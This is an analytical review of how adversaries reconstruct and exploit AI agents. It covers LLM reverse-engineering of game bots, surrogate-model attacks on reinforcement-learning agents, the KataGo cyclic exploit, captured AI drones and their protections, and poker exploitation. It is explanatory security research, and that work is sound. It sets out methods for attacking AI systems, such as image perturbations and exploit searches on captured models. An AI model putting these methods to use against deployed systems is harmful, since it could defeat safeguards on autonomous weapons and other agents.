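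Plans designed in a simulation can also depend on its mistakes. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from planning how defenders should drive attackers away from something valuable. In one simplified model, defenders kept repelling attackers even after the attackers had almost certainly destroyed them. The planning program exploited these "ghost" defenders, and the model greatly overestimated how well the defence would work.

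The more basic limitation is that the defenders in both classification studies don't learn the tactics from the enemy. The researchers wrote the four tactics themselves and could run them as often as they liked, which amounts to gray-box access to every candidate. Only the final step, picking the right candidate, would happen against a real swarm. At ten a day, 4,800 real engagements would take about 16 months and 72,000 almost 20 years, and someone would also have to know which tactic the enemy had used in each. Peltier and colleagues looked at real data from a swarm competition between US service academies, but it covered only about ten engagements, with vehicle failures and communication problems, and was of little use to them.

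If the attackers use a fifth tactic, the network will also still classify it as one of its four, perhaps with high confidence. The researchers assume that the attackers all use the same tactic and never switch, and that the defenders see every attacker's complete path. They acknowledge that real tactics are likely to be much more complex. Telling four known tactics apart takes only two bits of information, so it makes sense that a fraction of one engagement can be enough.

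### Reconstructing a policy from its moves

An adversary without a list of tactics has to work out the target's policy from scratch. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can do this. The targets were 75 hidden programs, 15 for each of five games, including poker, a snake game called BattleSnake and a tank battle called RoboCode. Language models had written the programs for earlier competitions, and each was 29 to 443 lines long. The task was to write a program that makes the same decisions as the target.

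In each of five rounds, the model received recordings of 20 games between the target and other programs, showing the situations the target faced and what it did in each. It also received a list of the cases in which its own latest program would have acted differently. It could then run up to five probes, each time writing an opponent to play the target. In total, it could study 100 recorded games and run up to 25 probes. To test the target in a particular situation, it had to steer the game there by playing, much as an adversary in the field would.

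GPT-5's notes on one BattleSnake target include the hypothesis that the target rules out unsafe moves, heads for the nearest food, and moves vertically when two moves would bring it equally close. To test the vertical preference, GPT-5 looked for a situation in which a vertical and a horizontal move would both shorten the distance. It also wrote a probe that avoided walls and other snakes, so that the game would last longer and include more varied situations. Weaker models tended to write less useful probes. For example, GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that stayed still.

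Rahmani and colleagues measured how differently each model's program and its target acted in games that the model hadn't used. This action distance, averaged over decisions, is 0 when the two programs act identically and 1 when they act completely differently. Each model began with a simple starter program, and its score was the share of the starter's distance from the target that it eliminated. With a basic set of tools, scores ranged from 34 percent for GPT-oss-120b to 72 percent for GPT-5. The best models reproduced a few of the 75 targets almost perfectly. Targets that played better were no harder to reconstruct. The scores are slightly inflated because they use each model's best program from the five rounds, and in 16 to 55 percent of cases the last program was worse than an earlier one.

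More thorough analysis improved the results without any more observed games. GPT-5.5's average distance fell from 0.15 with the basic tools to 0.12 with better ones, and to 0.08, a score of 83 percent, when it also spent more effort on reasoning. An adversary can therefore make up for some missing interaction by analysing its recordings more thoroughly. Stronger models have come out since, so today's scores would probably be higher.

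The models sometimes learned less from watching the target than they could have from a similar program. In RoboCode, three of the four models compared in detail did worse than the closest of five programs drawn at random from the rest of the pool. An adversary that already has programs like the target's might do better to start from one of them.

The same four models also attempted the task without probes:

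| Model | Average distance, watching only | Average distance, watching and probing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Rahmani and colleagues report that probing helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, but their printed averages show worse results with probing in five. The mean gain was only 0.013, and much of it could be chance. When Gemma 4 31B attempted the same target repeatedly in Halite, a game about capturing territory, its final results had a standard deviation of about 0.21. If other models vary as much, two averages over 15 targets would typically differ by about 0.075 by chance, and the largest gain from probing in any game was 0.087. DeepSeek's gain of 0.066 in poker may come almost entirely from one program that failed to run in the condition without probes. A failed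 program counts as a distance of 1, and the spread of DeepSeek's results without probes is what one would expect if one of the 15 programs had failed.

Probing may still be useful in other settings. In the recorded games, the target already faced 20 opponents a round, which probably covered many of the situations that a probe would have created. A probe also takes effort, since the model has to write a working opponent and has fewer steps left for improving its reconstruction. Probing should help more when ordinary encounters are all alike, as with the convoys, than when they are as varied as these games.

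### Using a reconstruction to win

The researchers also tested whether a reconstruction helps to beat the target. Five language models wrote programs to play against 20 of the targets in four of the games, and could revise their programs over five rounds of 30 games each. In some runs, a model worked "blind", with only the rules and the results of each round. In others, it also received a reconstruction of the target or the target's true source code. For all five models, the average win rate was lowest when they worked blind, higher with the reconstruction, and highest with the true code.

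For GPT-5 the three win rates were close together. It did well even when blind, and most of the advantage the true code gave it in the first round had disappeared by the fifth. Models that did poorly when blind generally gained the most from a reconstruction, and the weakest ones kept their advantage because they improved little from one round to the next. This suggests that a reconstruction is mainly a substitute for practice. It may matter more to an adversary limited to a few engagements than to one that can have a hundred.

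The test probably makes reconstructions look better than they usually are, because the researchers chose the targets that the models had reconstructed most accurately. It may also understate what an exploit could achieve, because the instructions advised the models against fragile tricks and recommended a sound program that took the target's habits into account. A search for any trick that beats the target, like the attack on KataGo, might gain much more from the true code. It might gain less from a reconstruction, since it would probably find mistakes that only the reconstruction makes.

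### How the target's design affects what an observer learns

Designers can make a swarm's workings harder to infer without hiding any of its movements. Tang, Leu and Abbass (2018), in *Networking the Boids is More Robust Against Adversarial Learning*, studied boids, simulated birds that flock by following three rules. Each boid steers towards the centre of its neighbours, matches their direction, and moves away from any that come too close. Each rule has a weight that determines how much it counts. Tang and colleagues compared classic flocks, in which a boid's neighbours are the others it can see, with flocks in which each boid has permanent communication links to certain others, however far away.

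A learning program then tried to recover the weights from the positions of all 100 boids. The program was given the three rules, but not the weights, the distance that counts as too close, or how far and how widely a boid can see. It tried many settings, simulated the flock with each, and kept those that best matched the observed movements. For the classic flock, it recovered the weights exactly from two time steps.

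The program failed on the linked flocks, and its error grew when it observed them for longer. With two time steps, the total error in the boids' predicted positions was between 2.6 and 4.1 distance units. With 16, it was between 327 and 429, or about three to four units per boid over a period in which each boid flies about 15 units. The program estimated the weight for matching direction as 0.03, 0.05 and 1.00 for the three types of network tested.

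The program failed because it was built on the assumption that boids react to the neighbours they can see, so no setting it tried could reproduce a linked flock. Tang and colleagues didn't test a program that allowed for links. That would be harder than modelling the classic flock, since any of 4,950 pairs of boids might be linked, but it might still succeed. An error that keeps growing as more data comes in also suggests that the model has the wrong form, and a careful adversary would then try another. So the study is good evidence that an unexpected design can mislead an observer at first, but weaker evidence that it would protect a swarm for long.

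The program's errors were smaller for linked flocks that had already settled into a steady formation, but it had not necessarily identified their rules more accurately. When all the boids fly the same way, many different settings predict nearly the same movement. Someone who wants to learn a swarm's rules therefore has reason to disturb it, as the unarmed defenders did in the Naval Postgraduate School simulations.

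### Targets that hide or react

In all these experiments, the target's rules stayed fixed and were not designed to mislead an observer. Rahmani and colleagues expect that agents would be substantially harder to reverse-engineer if they responded to being watched or probed.

Even a fixed target can behave in ways an observer never sees. If it does something unusual in 1 percent of games, someone who watches 100 games has a 37 percent chance of missing it. Yet an exploit may depend on that behaviour, as it did with the rings in Go. Rahmani and colleagues point out that different programs can behave almost identically over any limited number of games. A probe can tell such programs apart only if the adversary already suspects where they differ.

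A target can also hide its rule by acting at random some of the time. Suppose the drone attacks the vehicle its rule picks only 70 percent of the time, instead of 90. The adversary would then need about 15 probes with parked trucks, instead of two or three, to become almost 99 percent sure which rule the drone follows. But in every engagement, the drone would also be three times as likely to attack the wrong vehicle. Its operators would give up less by keeping some behaviour out of sight until it is needed, for example by using simpler software in exercises and in the first weeks of a war. Anything the adversary learned from watching earlier might then be out of date when it mattered.

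Switching tactics between engagements would help the swarm less against defenders who can recognise a tactic within 20 time steps, because they can respond during the same engagement. The swarm would have to switch partway through, and defenders could then recognise the new tactic too.

Another risk of probing is that the other side may notice it. If the adversary parks two trucks in an odd arrangement several days in a row, the drone's operators can tell what it is trying to learn. They could change the rule, or have the drone attack the wrong truck whenever it encounters that arrangement. The second response would be worse for the adversary, because its results would look clear and consistent but point to the wrong rule. The adversary can lower this risk by hiding its probes in ordinary traffic and varying their setup, but it would then complete fewer probes before the next software update.

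## Surrogate models and captured copies

An adversary that can probe a target only a few times before its next software update can do most of its searching away from the target. It builds a surrogate, or stand-in model, from recordings of the target or from a similar system, and runs it in a simulation. It searches for exploits there for as long as its computing time lasts, then tries only the best few in real engagements.

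Searching a surrogate offline could greatly reduce the number of engagements an adversary needs. In the hypothetical case of the drone that hunts trucks on a supply road, ordinary driving succeeds 20 percent of the time. Suppose an offline search gives the drivers a list of manoeuvres, each with a 30 percent chance of being one that always works, and they try each one until it either fails or succeeds three times in a row. They would need about six engagements on average to find a good one, or about 13 if the first eight were useless, compared with about 137 for blind trial and retesting. But these figures assume that the manoeuvres succeed or fail independently. If the surrogate is wrong about something basic, the manoeuvres could all fail together.

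### Three sources of error

The surrogate may not act like the target. Small errors add up over an engagement, and exploits tend to lead the target into situations that the recordings hardly cover.

The simulated world may also be wrong. A simulation of Go can be perfect because the rules describe everything that can happen, but a simulation of a drone attack has to reproduce light, dust, camera blur and the way the drone flies. RAND's printed patterns did much worse outdoors than in digital tests even though the researchers had the real recognition models, so a poor surrogate can't explain the difference.

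Finally, the exploit may fit the surrogate too closely. Suppose the drivers compare 1,000 manoeuvres, all of which really succeed 20 percent of the time. The surrogate's estimates are right on average, but each is typically off by 10 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best-looking manoeuvre will appear to succeed about 52 percent of the time. With a million manoeuvres, that figure rises to about 69 percent. The search picks the manoeuvre the surrogate overestimates most, so searching longer widens the gap between the estimated and real success rates. Averaging four surrogates with unrelated errors would lower the 52 percent to 36, but surrogates that learned from the same recordings probably share many of their errors.

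An exact copy of the target removes the first and third errors until the target changes, but it does not remove errors that come from simulating the world.

### Imitating the target during play

In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) trained an adversary to beat a target agent and built a surrogate of the target at the same time. The targets were simulated bodies that wrestle, block a runner or take part in a penalty kick.

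One network, the imitator, learns to act like the target. Another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from recordings of the target, and the imitator learns to fool it. At every step, the imitator predicts the target's next action, and the adversary uses the prediction to choose its own. Because recordings are scarce early in training, Bui and colleagues also tried an enhanced imitator, which learns both to copy the target and to make the adversary do badly.

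They played 1,000 games for each result:

| Game | Ordinary opponent's wins | Gleave and colleagues' method | Later method without an imitator | With imitator | With enhanced imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick And Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

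The imitator doubled the win rate in Sumo Humans, helped somewhat in Kick And Defend, and didn't help in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Ants the target can easily force a draw by jumping to the ground, and the adversaries mostly learned to draw too.

In another test, Bui and colleagues hid the target from the trained adversary but still gave it the imitator's predictions. It won 69 percent of games in Sumo Humans, while the later method without an imitator won 1 percent, so the predictions contained useful information. But the imitator apparently still received the full state of the game, so this doesn't show that an adversary could succeed without observing the target.

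Even with the surrogate, the adversary and the imitator both kept learning from live games against the real target. The experiments took 45 million steps in total, including some experiments in which the researchers retrained the targets. The drivers see about 120 of the drone's decisions a day, so they would need about ten years to see even a hundredth of that number.

Training the imitator alongside the adversary has a theoretical justification. Suppose the imitator learned while the adversary followed policy $\pi^{\alpha}$, and now has to imitate the target while the adversary follows a different policy $\pi^{\alpha*}$. Bui and colleagues prove that

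$$\text{shortfall} \le 2K \max_s \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{\alpha}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi^{\alpha*}(\cdot|s)\big)}$$

where the shortfall is how far the imitator's score on its own training objective is from the best possible, $s$ is a situation, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The constant $K$ grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is how much each later step counts compared with the one before. At a typical value of 0.99, that factor is 10,000, so the bound is far too loose to predict an actual loss. It does show the problem with a purely offline search, though. The further the adversary moves from the behaviour it used while making the recordings, the weaker the guarantee becomes. An adversary with few engagements could compromise by searching offline, playing a few real games with the result, and retraining the surrogate on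 those games before it searches again.

### Learning from overheard signals

A surrogate doesn't have to do the same task as the target. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) studies an adversary that can't act in the target's environment and can only eavesdrop. In the paper's example, a vehicle sends its camera images by radio to a server, which chooses an action and sends it back. The adversary may overhear some of these signals but not others.

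The target agents played Atari video games, and the researchers trained a different surrogate for each combination of signals:

| What the adversary overhears | What the surrogate learns |
|---|---|
| Images only | To predict the next image |
| Images and rewards | To predict how much reward will follow |
| Images and actions | To predict the target's action |
| All three | Any of these, plus when to attack |

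The first of these is possible because consecutive images show what the target did. In Breakout, where a player moves a paddle to hit a ball, a network that predicts the next image has to learn where the target will move the paddle. In Seaquest, fish also move across the screen, so the images are a noisier signal of what the target did.

An adversary that eavesdrops on everything can also choose when to attack. For each action the target could take, it predicts the next image and estimates the reward that would follow. It attacks when the estimates differ widely, because a wrong action would then greatly reduce the target's reward.

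The adversary calculates a faint alteration that misleads the surrogate, then adds it to the image before it reaches the target. Inkawhich and colleagues found that such alterations significantly reduced the performance of agents trained with two common learning methods, even though the surrogates had learned different tasks from the agents. The researchers suggest that networks trained on related tasks rely on similar features of the image. If so, an adversary could learn something about a drone's weaknesses from any network that recognises vehicles.

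The attack still needs a lot of access, because the adversary has to see the images the target receives and change them before they arrive. A drone that processes everything on board doesn't transmit its images or actions. No drone transmits a reward, although an operator's report that a strike succeeded would reveal much the same information.

### How much an attack loses on the real target

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* gives a recent measurement of what attacks lose when an adversary builds them on a substitute policy. The targets were four agents, each trained with a different algorithm to play Breakout. The attacks altered the images that the agents saw. In one condition the attacker had full knowledge of the target. In the other it trained a substitute in the same game, worked out its attack on that, and then used the attack on the real target. The table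 gives average scores over the four targets, so a lower score means a more successful attack:

| Attack | Built with full knowledge | Built on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 396 | 395 |
| FGSM, which follows the network's gradient at each image | 36 | 124 |
| PA-AD, a trained attacker | 53 | 109 |
| TSGE, which uses a deceptive policy | 20 | 60 |
| AAT, the paper's own method | 7 | 23 |

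The researchers attribute much of FGSM's loss of effectiveness to overfitting, meaning that its alterations exploit details of the substitute's decision-making that the real target doesn't share. Even so, FGSM still did about 75 percent of the damage it did with full knowledge of the target, and AAT did about 96 percent. FGSM lost more of its effectiveness in some of the other simulated bodies they attacked.

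AAT limits overfitting by distrusting very promising estimates. If $A$ is the estimated benefit of an alteration, the method uses

$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1+\lambda |A|}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strong the correction is. With $\lambda = 1$, an estimate of 0.1 becomes 0.09, while an estimate of 10 becomes 0.91. This reduces the influence of exactly those estimates that are most likely to be the surrogate's mistakes, like the manoeuvre that seemed to succeed 52 percent of the time.

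Transferred attacks were also less consistent. The standard deviation of the target's score under AAT was between 2.5 and 3.8 with full knowledge and between 6.2 and 8.7 with a substitute. An adversary that gets only a few engagements may care about this variation as much as about the average score.

A surrogate can also supply examples of successful attacks. In the game Seaquest, one target scored about 2,385 without interference. AAT cut this to 360 when it learned from 20,000 recorded episodes of attacks that had removed more than 80 percent of the target's score, but only to 2,326 when it learned from 20,000 episodes of random attacks that had removed less than half. An army couldn't collect 20,000 successful attacks on a real drone, but with enough computing power it could generate them on a surrogate.

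The conditions behind these results still favoured the attacker, which could train its substitute in the target's own game, with no simulation error, and alter the target's images directly. The losses would probably be larger for an adversary that has to drive a truck in front of a camera.

### What carried over from KataGo

In Go, the adversary can affect the target's input only by playing moves. Wang and colleagues tried the cyclic adversary unchanged against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo, compared with more than 95 percent against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Given the sample sizes, the true win rates could be anywhere from about 3 to 12 percent against Leela Zero and about 1 to 8 percent against ELF OpenGo.

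Even the best human players almost never beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, so some of the exploit must have carried over from KataGo. But at its win rates against them, the adversary would need 48 games against Leela Zero, or 84 against ELF OpenGo, for a 95 percent chance of winning at least one. It was still predicting KataGo's replies, and these opponents kept replying differently.

A human did much better. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on a public Go server. The expert also won after giving the program three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given nine extra stones would almost certainly beat any opponent.

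Part of the difference comes from the choice of opponent. JBXKata005 is someone else's version of KataGo, so it probably resembles the original target more than Leela Zero does. Leela Zero is a fairer comparison. The expert also beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits a move, more than twice as many as it had against the adversary, but the paper doesn't give a win rate. Other players have since used the exploit against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. FineArt is a closed-source commercial program owned by the Chinese company Tencent, so an exploit found in an open program has carried over to at least one closed one.

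The expert followed the adversary's general plan rather than memorising moves. The plan was to lure the program into forming a ring around a small group and then surround the ring. The expert also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. Against KataGo, the expert had set up the inner group by move 36 and surrounded the ring by move 122. Against Leela Zero, the expert used the same plan with different moves and reached these stages by moves 61 and 156.

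Exploits therefore vary in how closely they are tied to one target. The most closely tied is a fixed sequence, which works only if the target gives the expected reply each time. The cyclic adversary was more flexible because it could respond to whatever happened, but it relied on predictions of one program's replies. The expert relied on the general idea that programs like this misjudge rings. Such an idea doesn't specify how to create the situation it describes, so it can still work when differences between targets would make a fixed sequence fail.

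An expert can also test ideas more easily in a few engagements. If a Go program never forms a ring, the expert knows that the luring failed and can try another way. If the program forms a ring and defends it correctly, it may not have the flaw at all. An adversary that just runs a trained policy sees only a loss in both cases.

But an idea works only on targets that share the flaw. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all learned by playing against themselves, with similar networks and search methods. Two drones from different manufacturers might have less in common. Some exploits, such as a faint pattern of altered pixels, may also contain no idea that a person could use.

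Exploits don't always transfer well between versions of one program either. The final cyclic adversary worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training but not against a much earlier one. When Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against that quarter-way version and another against the newest, each did better against the version it had trained on, even though the newest version was the stronger player. An army that captures an old drone may therefore learn less about the current one than it expects.

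### What captured drones have revealed

A drone that chooses its own targets without a radio link has to carry its model on board, and some drones fail to explode. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones carried cameras and small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. Some of the AI-equipped drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, and Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two.

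Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had no encryption. Ukrainian experts could view the terrain images it used to stay on course, and they examined code that showed what kinds of objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says the system had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, but the only evidence of what was on them is the account of the Ukrainian officials and experts.

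How much a find like this helps depends on what the adversary recovers:

| What the adversary recovers | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Wreckage in which it can identify the computer | Buy the same hardware |
| Readable files, such as maps and a list of targets | Rule out many possible explanations of the drone's behaviour |
| A working computer with a model it can't read | Show the target chosen images and watch its decisions |
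| The model itself | Run many copies at once and examine the weights |

The published accounts of the Molniya put Ukraine in the second row. Neither article reports that anyone ran the recognition model or recovered its weights, but a list of target categories is useful on its own. If the list narrows 1,000 possible rules to eight, the adversary needs at least three clear yes-or-no answers to find the right one, instead of at least ten. The list also shows the adversary what its decoys should look like.

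A Russian claim would belong in the third row. In December 2026, Mironov reported for the Russian state outlet Vesti that engineers had got into the onboard computer of a Ukrainian Hornet attack drone (*Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"*). Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer of a Russian drone developer, told the news agency TASS that the engineers had made the computer fly simulated missions, in which it found and destroyed targets, until they understood how it worked. He also said they had gained access to Ukrainian protocols and data libraries.

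Kuzyakin is the only person the article quotes, and he has an obvious interest in the claim. The idea is plausible, since engineers commonly test a drone's computer by connecting it to a simulator. If the claim is true, Russia can do with the Hornet some of what Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. But Mironov doesn't report that the engineers found an exploit, and they would still have to search for one after getting the target running.

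The last two rows differ mostly in speed. The attack on KataGo used about 30 billion queries. One captured computer that processes 30 images a second would need about 32 years to answer that many. An adversary who had the model itself and ran it 1,000 times a second on each of 1,000 processors would need about eight hours. Attacks that use fewer queries narrow this gap, and one captured computer may be enough for them.

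Besides its recognition model, a drone has software that prepares the camera's images, follows an object from one image to the next, and decides when to attack. An alteration that fools the model in a single image may make no difference if the tracking software has a record of the vehicle from the preceding images. To search for exploits against the whole agent, the adversary needs this software too, or a surrogate for it.

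An army that uses many such drones can't count on all of them being destroyed. If one in ten lands intact enough to recover, a group of six has a 47 percent chance of leaving at least one recoverable drone, and a group of 50 has a 99.5 percent chance.

### Encryption, tamper protection and off-board computing

Encryption would have hidden the Molniya's files from someone who only read its storage. But the drone has to decrypt its model to use it, and without a radio link it can't fetch the key, so it must either carry the key or receive it before take-off. If the key disappears when the power goes off, a crashed drone may reveal very little, but the drone also can't restart after a brief power failure in flight.

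Tamper protection is meant to keep the key safe in a captured drone, for example by storing it in a chip that erases it if someone opens the case. This adds cost, which matters for a weapon that an army wants to make cheaply and expects to lose in large numbers. Tamper protection may still be enough to prevent the situation in the last row of the table.

Neither measure necessarily keeps the adversary out of the third. If a captured drone still starts up, the adversary can query it through its camera without reading anything inside. To prevent this, the drone has to be unusable without authorization. It could, for instance, require a code before each flight or stop working after a set date. The adversary would then have to defeat that check or use drones that were already running when it captured them.

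The most thorough protection is to keep the model off the drone. If the drone sends its images to a computer elsewhere and receives instructions, its wreckage contains no model to recover. But GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* explains that the drone then depends on a link that an enemy can jam or exploit. The link also carries images one way and actions the other, as in the snooping study. Encryption can protect both, but an enemy may still be able to jam the signal.

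The Molniya's designers made the opposite choice. The drone has no link to jam or overhear, but an enemy may be able to recover the model from every one that fails to explode. GovAI expects armies to combine the two approaches, running the most capable models off board or on a few large, expensive systems and simpler ones on small drones. Adversaries would then capture the simpler models most often. This may change once models as capable as today's best fit on most drones, which GovAI estimates will take at least one to three years. GovAI also notes that leading American AI companies may refuse to let armies run their models in combat zones because an enemy could steal the weights.

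### Shared components

The Jetson Orin, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars, has turned up in several Russian weapons. Ukraine's military intelligence found it in the V2U, an attack drone that looks for targets on its own (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Tom's Hardware lists it among the parts of the Shahed MS001 drone, and The Insider reports that one was found in the S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile. GovAI describes the Jetson line as the most widely used chips for running AI on drones.

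These weapons may run different models even if they use the same computer, so an exploit against one won't necessarily work against another. But an adversary that recovers software from one of them can buy the hardware it was written for, which removes a practical obstacle.

There is some evidence that these weapons share more than the chip. TechRadar reports that a recovered Molniya had an onboard setup previously seen only on the V2U. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, thinks Russia is using the V2U to train its neural network. If both drones run versions of the same network, Ukraine could learn about one by capturing the other, much as Go players used an exploit found in KataGo against related programs.

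Open-weight models could give an adversary a starting point even if it never captures a system. Anyone can download them, and GovAI points out that they avoid many of the restrictions that companies place on military use. If an army fine-tunes one on its own pictures of vehicles, an enemy that identifies the original model can search it for exploits first. Fine-tuning may remove some flaws and add others, so the enemy would still have to test what it finds. But even a poor guess can be enough against a simple target, as it was in RAND's classifier test.

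### Leaked outputs

A target can also reveal its decisions while operating. If a drone sends its operator video with a box around the vehicle it has selected, anyone who can read the signal learns what the drone saw and what it chose, which are the pairs of observations and actions that an imitator needs. If the video also shows the model's confidence, the adversary can use attacks that rely on confidence scores, which need far fewer queries. An army that publishes footage of its strikes might give away the same information.

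Some links reveal less. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes a modem in the V2U that uses a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, so the drone's traffic passes through a network in the country it is attacking. If that traffic is well encrypted, Ukraine might learn only when and where the drone connects. That could help Ukraine find the drone but not learn much about how it chooses its targets.

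### How long a copy stays useful

A captured copy shows how the drone worked on the day it was lost. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that target-recognition models need continuous updates with new data because enemies keep changing how they hide. A defender may therefore replace the captured version through routine updates, even without knowing about the capture.

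The adversary's computing power partly determines whether it can finish in time. The cyclic exploit took 2,223 GPU-days. If the work divides evenly, 100 GPUs could do it in about three weeks, just within the 30-day update cycle of the drone on the supply road. Adapting an earlier exploit to a new version of KataGo took as little as 293 GPU-days, or about three days on the same GPUs. An adversary that captures each new version early could therefore keep up with monthly updates if its simulation is accurate enough for the exploits to work outdoors. One that captures a drone in the last week of the cycle would have to rely on its exploit also working on the next version.

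## Acting on a few observations: poker and public matches against AI

An adversary with no copy of the target, or only an outdated one, has to act on a model built from a few observations. It can play the best response to that model, which wins the most if the model is right. It can ignore the model and play cautiously, as though the target made no mistakes. Or it can hedge, accepting a smaller gain to limit its loss if the model is wrong. Much of the research on this choice uses poker, where players act without seeing each other's cards.

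### How a best response can backfire

*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* uses a very small betting game. The target gets a king or a jack with equal probability, and the adversary always holds a queen. Each player first puts $1 in the pot. The target then bets $10 or $1, and the adversary calls or folds. If it calls, the higher card wins the whole pot, and if it folds, it loses its $1.

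Suppose the adversary has counted bets over many hands and knows that the target bets big 60 percent of the time. A target that bets big with every king and a fifth of its jacks would do this, but so would one that bets big with every jack and a fifth of its kings. The right answers to them are opposite. The table shows the adversary's average result per hand:

| How the adversary plays | Target bets big with all kings, a fifth of jacks | Target bets big with all jacks, a fifth of kings |
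|---|---|---|
| Cautiously: calls all small bets and a quarter of big ones | −$0.75 | −$0.15 |
| Folds to big bets, calls small ones | +$0.20 | −$1.40 |
| Calls big bets, folds to small ones | −$4.80 | +$4.00 |

Cautious play never loses more than $0.75 a hand on average, whatever the target does. A best response to the wrong target can lose more than six times as much. If the cards stay hidden, as the paper assumes, the adversary can't tell which target it faces by counting bets, no matter how many it counts. If a call reveals the target's card, and the adversary starts from even odds, seeing a king on both of two calls makes the first target 96 percent likely. But against that target, each call to a big bet costs $6.33 more on average than folding.

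A target can also mislead an adversary on purpose. Suppose the target bets big on every hand for 100 hands. The adversary correctly learns that half of these bets are bluffs, starts calling all of them, and breaks even. The target gives up about $75 compared with perfect play. It then bets big only with kings. If the adversary keeps relying on what it learned and calls every bet, it loses $4.50 a hand, and the target recovers its $75 in 20 hands.

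### Hedging against a wrong model

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a hedge called the restricted Nash response. The adversary imagines that the target follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays whatever would hurt the adversary most. It then chooses the policy $\sigma$ that maximises

$$p\,u(\sigma,\hat\pi) + (1-p)\,\min_{\pi'} u(\sigma,\pi')$$

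where $\hat\pi$ is the model, $\pi'$ is any policy the target might use instead, and $u$ is the adversary's average winnings. With $p = 0$ this is cautious play, and with $p = 1$ it is a best response. In the king-and-jack game, an adversary that has watched the target bet big on every hand should start calling everything only if $p$ is above 5/6. Below that, it should stay with cautious play, and the deception gains the target nothing.

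Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10<sup>18</sup> possible states. They measured winnings in millibets, or thousandths of a small bet. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets a hand. To model a target, they counted what it did in each situation, usually over 5 million hands, though 1 million gave reasonable results. This requires seeing the target's cards, because they are part of the situation.

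One of their targets was PsOpti4, an early poker program that plays fairly close to perfectly. These are the results in millibets per hand:

| Adversary's policy | Against PsOpti4 | Average against seven other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 |
| Restricted Nash response to PsOpti4 | 85 | 37 |
| Cautious play | 36 | 59 |

The best choice depends on how sure the adversary is that it is facing PsOpti4. If the other seven programs are equally likely alternatives, cautious play does best when the probability of PsOpti4 is below about 31 percent, hedging does best between about 31 and 80 percent, and the full best response does best above that. These thresholds are rough because the results against PsOpti4 could be off by 20 millibets.

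Hedging also helps when the target changes slightly. Two of the programs differed only in how long they had trained. The best response to one won 75 millibets a hand from the other, 30 percent less than the best response to that other program won. For the hedged policies, the drop was only about 5 percent. An adversary that expects a software update therefore has some reason to hedge even if its model of the current version is very good.

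An adversary may not need to model the target at all. Johanson and colleagues prepared hedged responses to four known programs, then let an adversary switch between them during 1,000-hand matches according to how much each was winning. Against two unfamiliar programs from a poker competition, this adversary did better than cautious play. A similar set of four full best responses did poorly. The switching rule used only the adversary's winnings, so the adversary didn't need to see the target's cards.

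### Trusting each estimate by its sample size

Using a single value of $p$ means trusting every part of the model equally, even though an adversary may have seen some situations thousands of times and others never. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that this mattered a great deal. When they built models from fewer than 100,000 hands, trusting the model more made the restricted Nash response both easier to beat and less profitable than cautious play, even though the observer saw both players' cards in every hand.

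Their alternative, the data-biased response, sets a separate level of trust for each situation. In one version, it is

$$P(n) = P_{\max}\cdot\min\left(\frac{n}{10},\,1\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of times the adversary has seen the target act in that situation and $P_{\max}$ is the most it will ever trust the model. After three observations, the trust is 30 percent of the maximum. In a situation the adversary has never seen, it is zero, so the adversary prepares for the worst.

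With only 100 or 1,000 hands, the data-biased response gained very little, but for $P_{\max}$ below 1 it also became only slightly easier to exploit. The method therefore makes it safe to act on a small sample, though the sample still provides little information about the opponent. Even a best response could win at most 28 millibets a hand from this target, so there was never much to gain.

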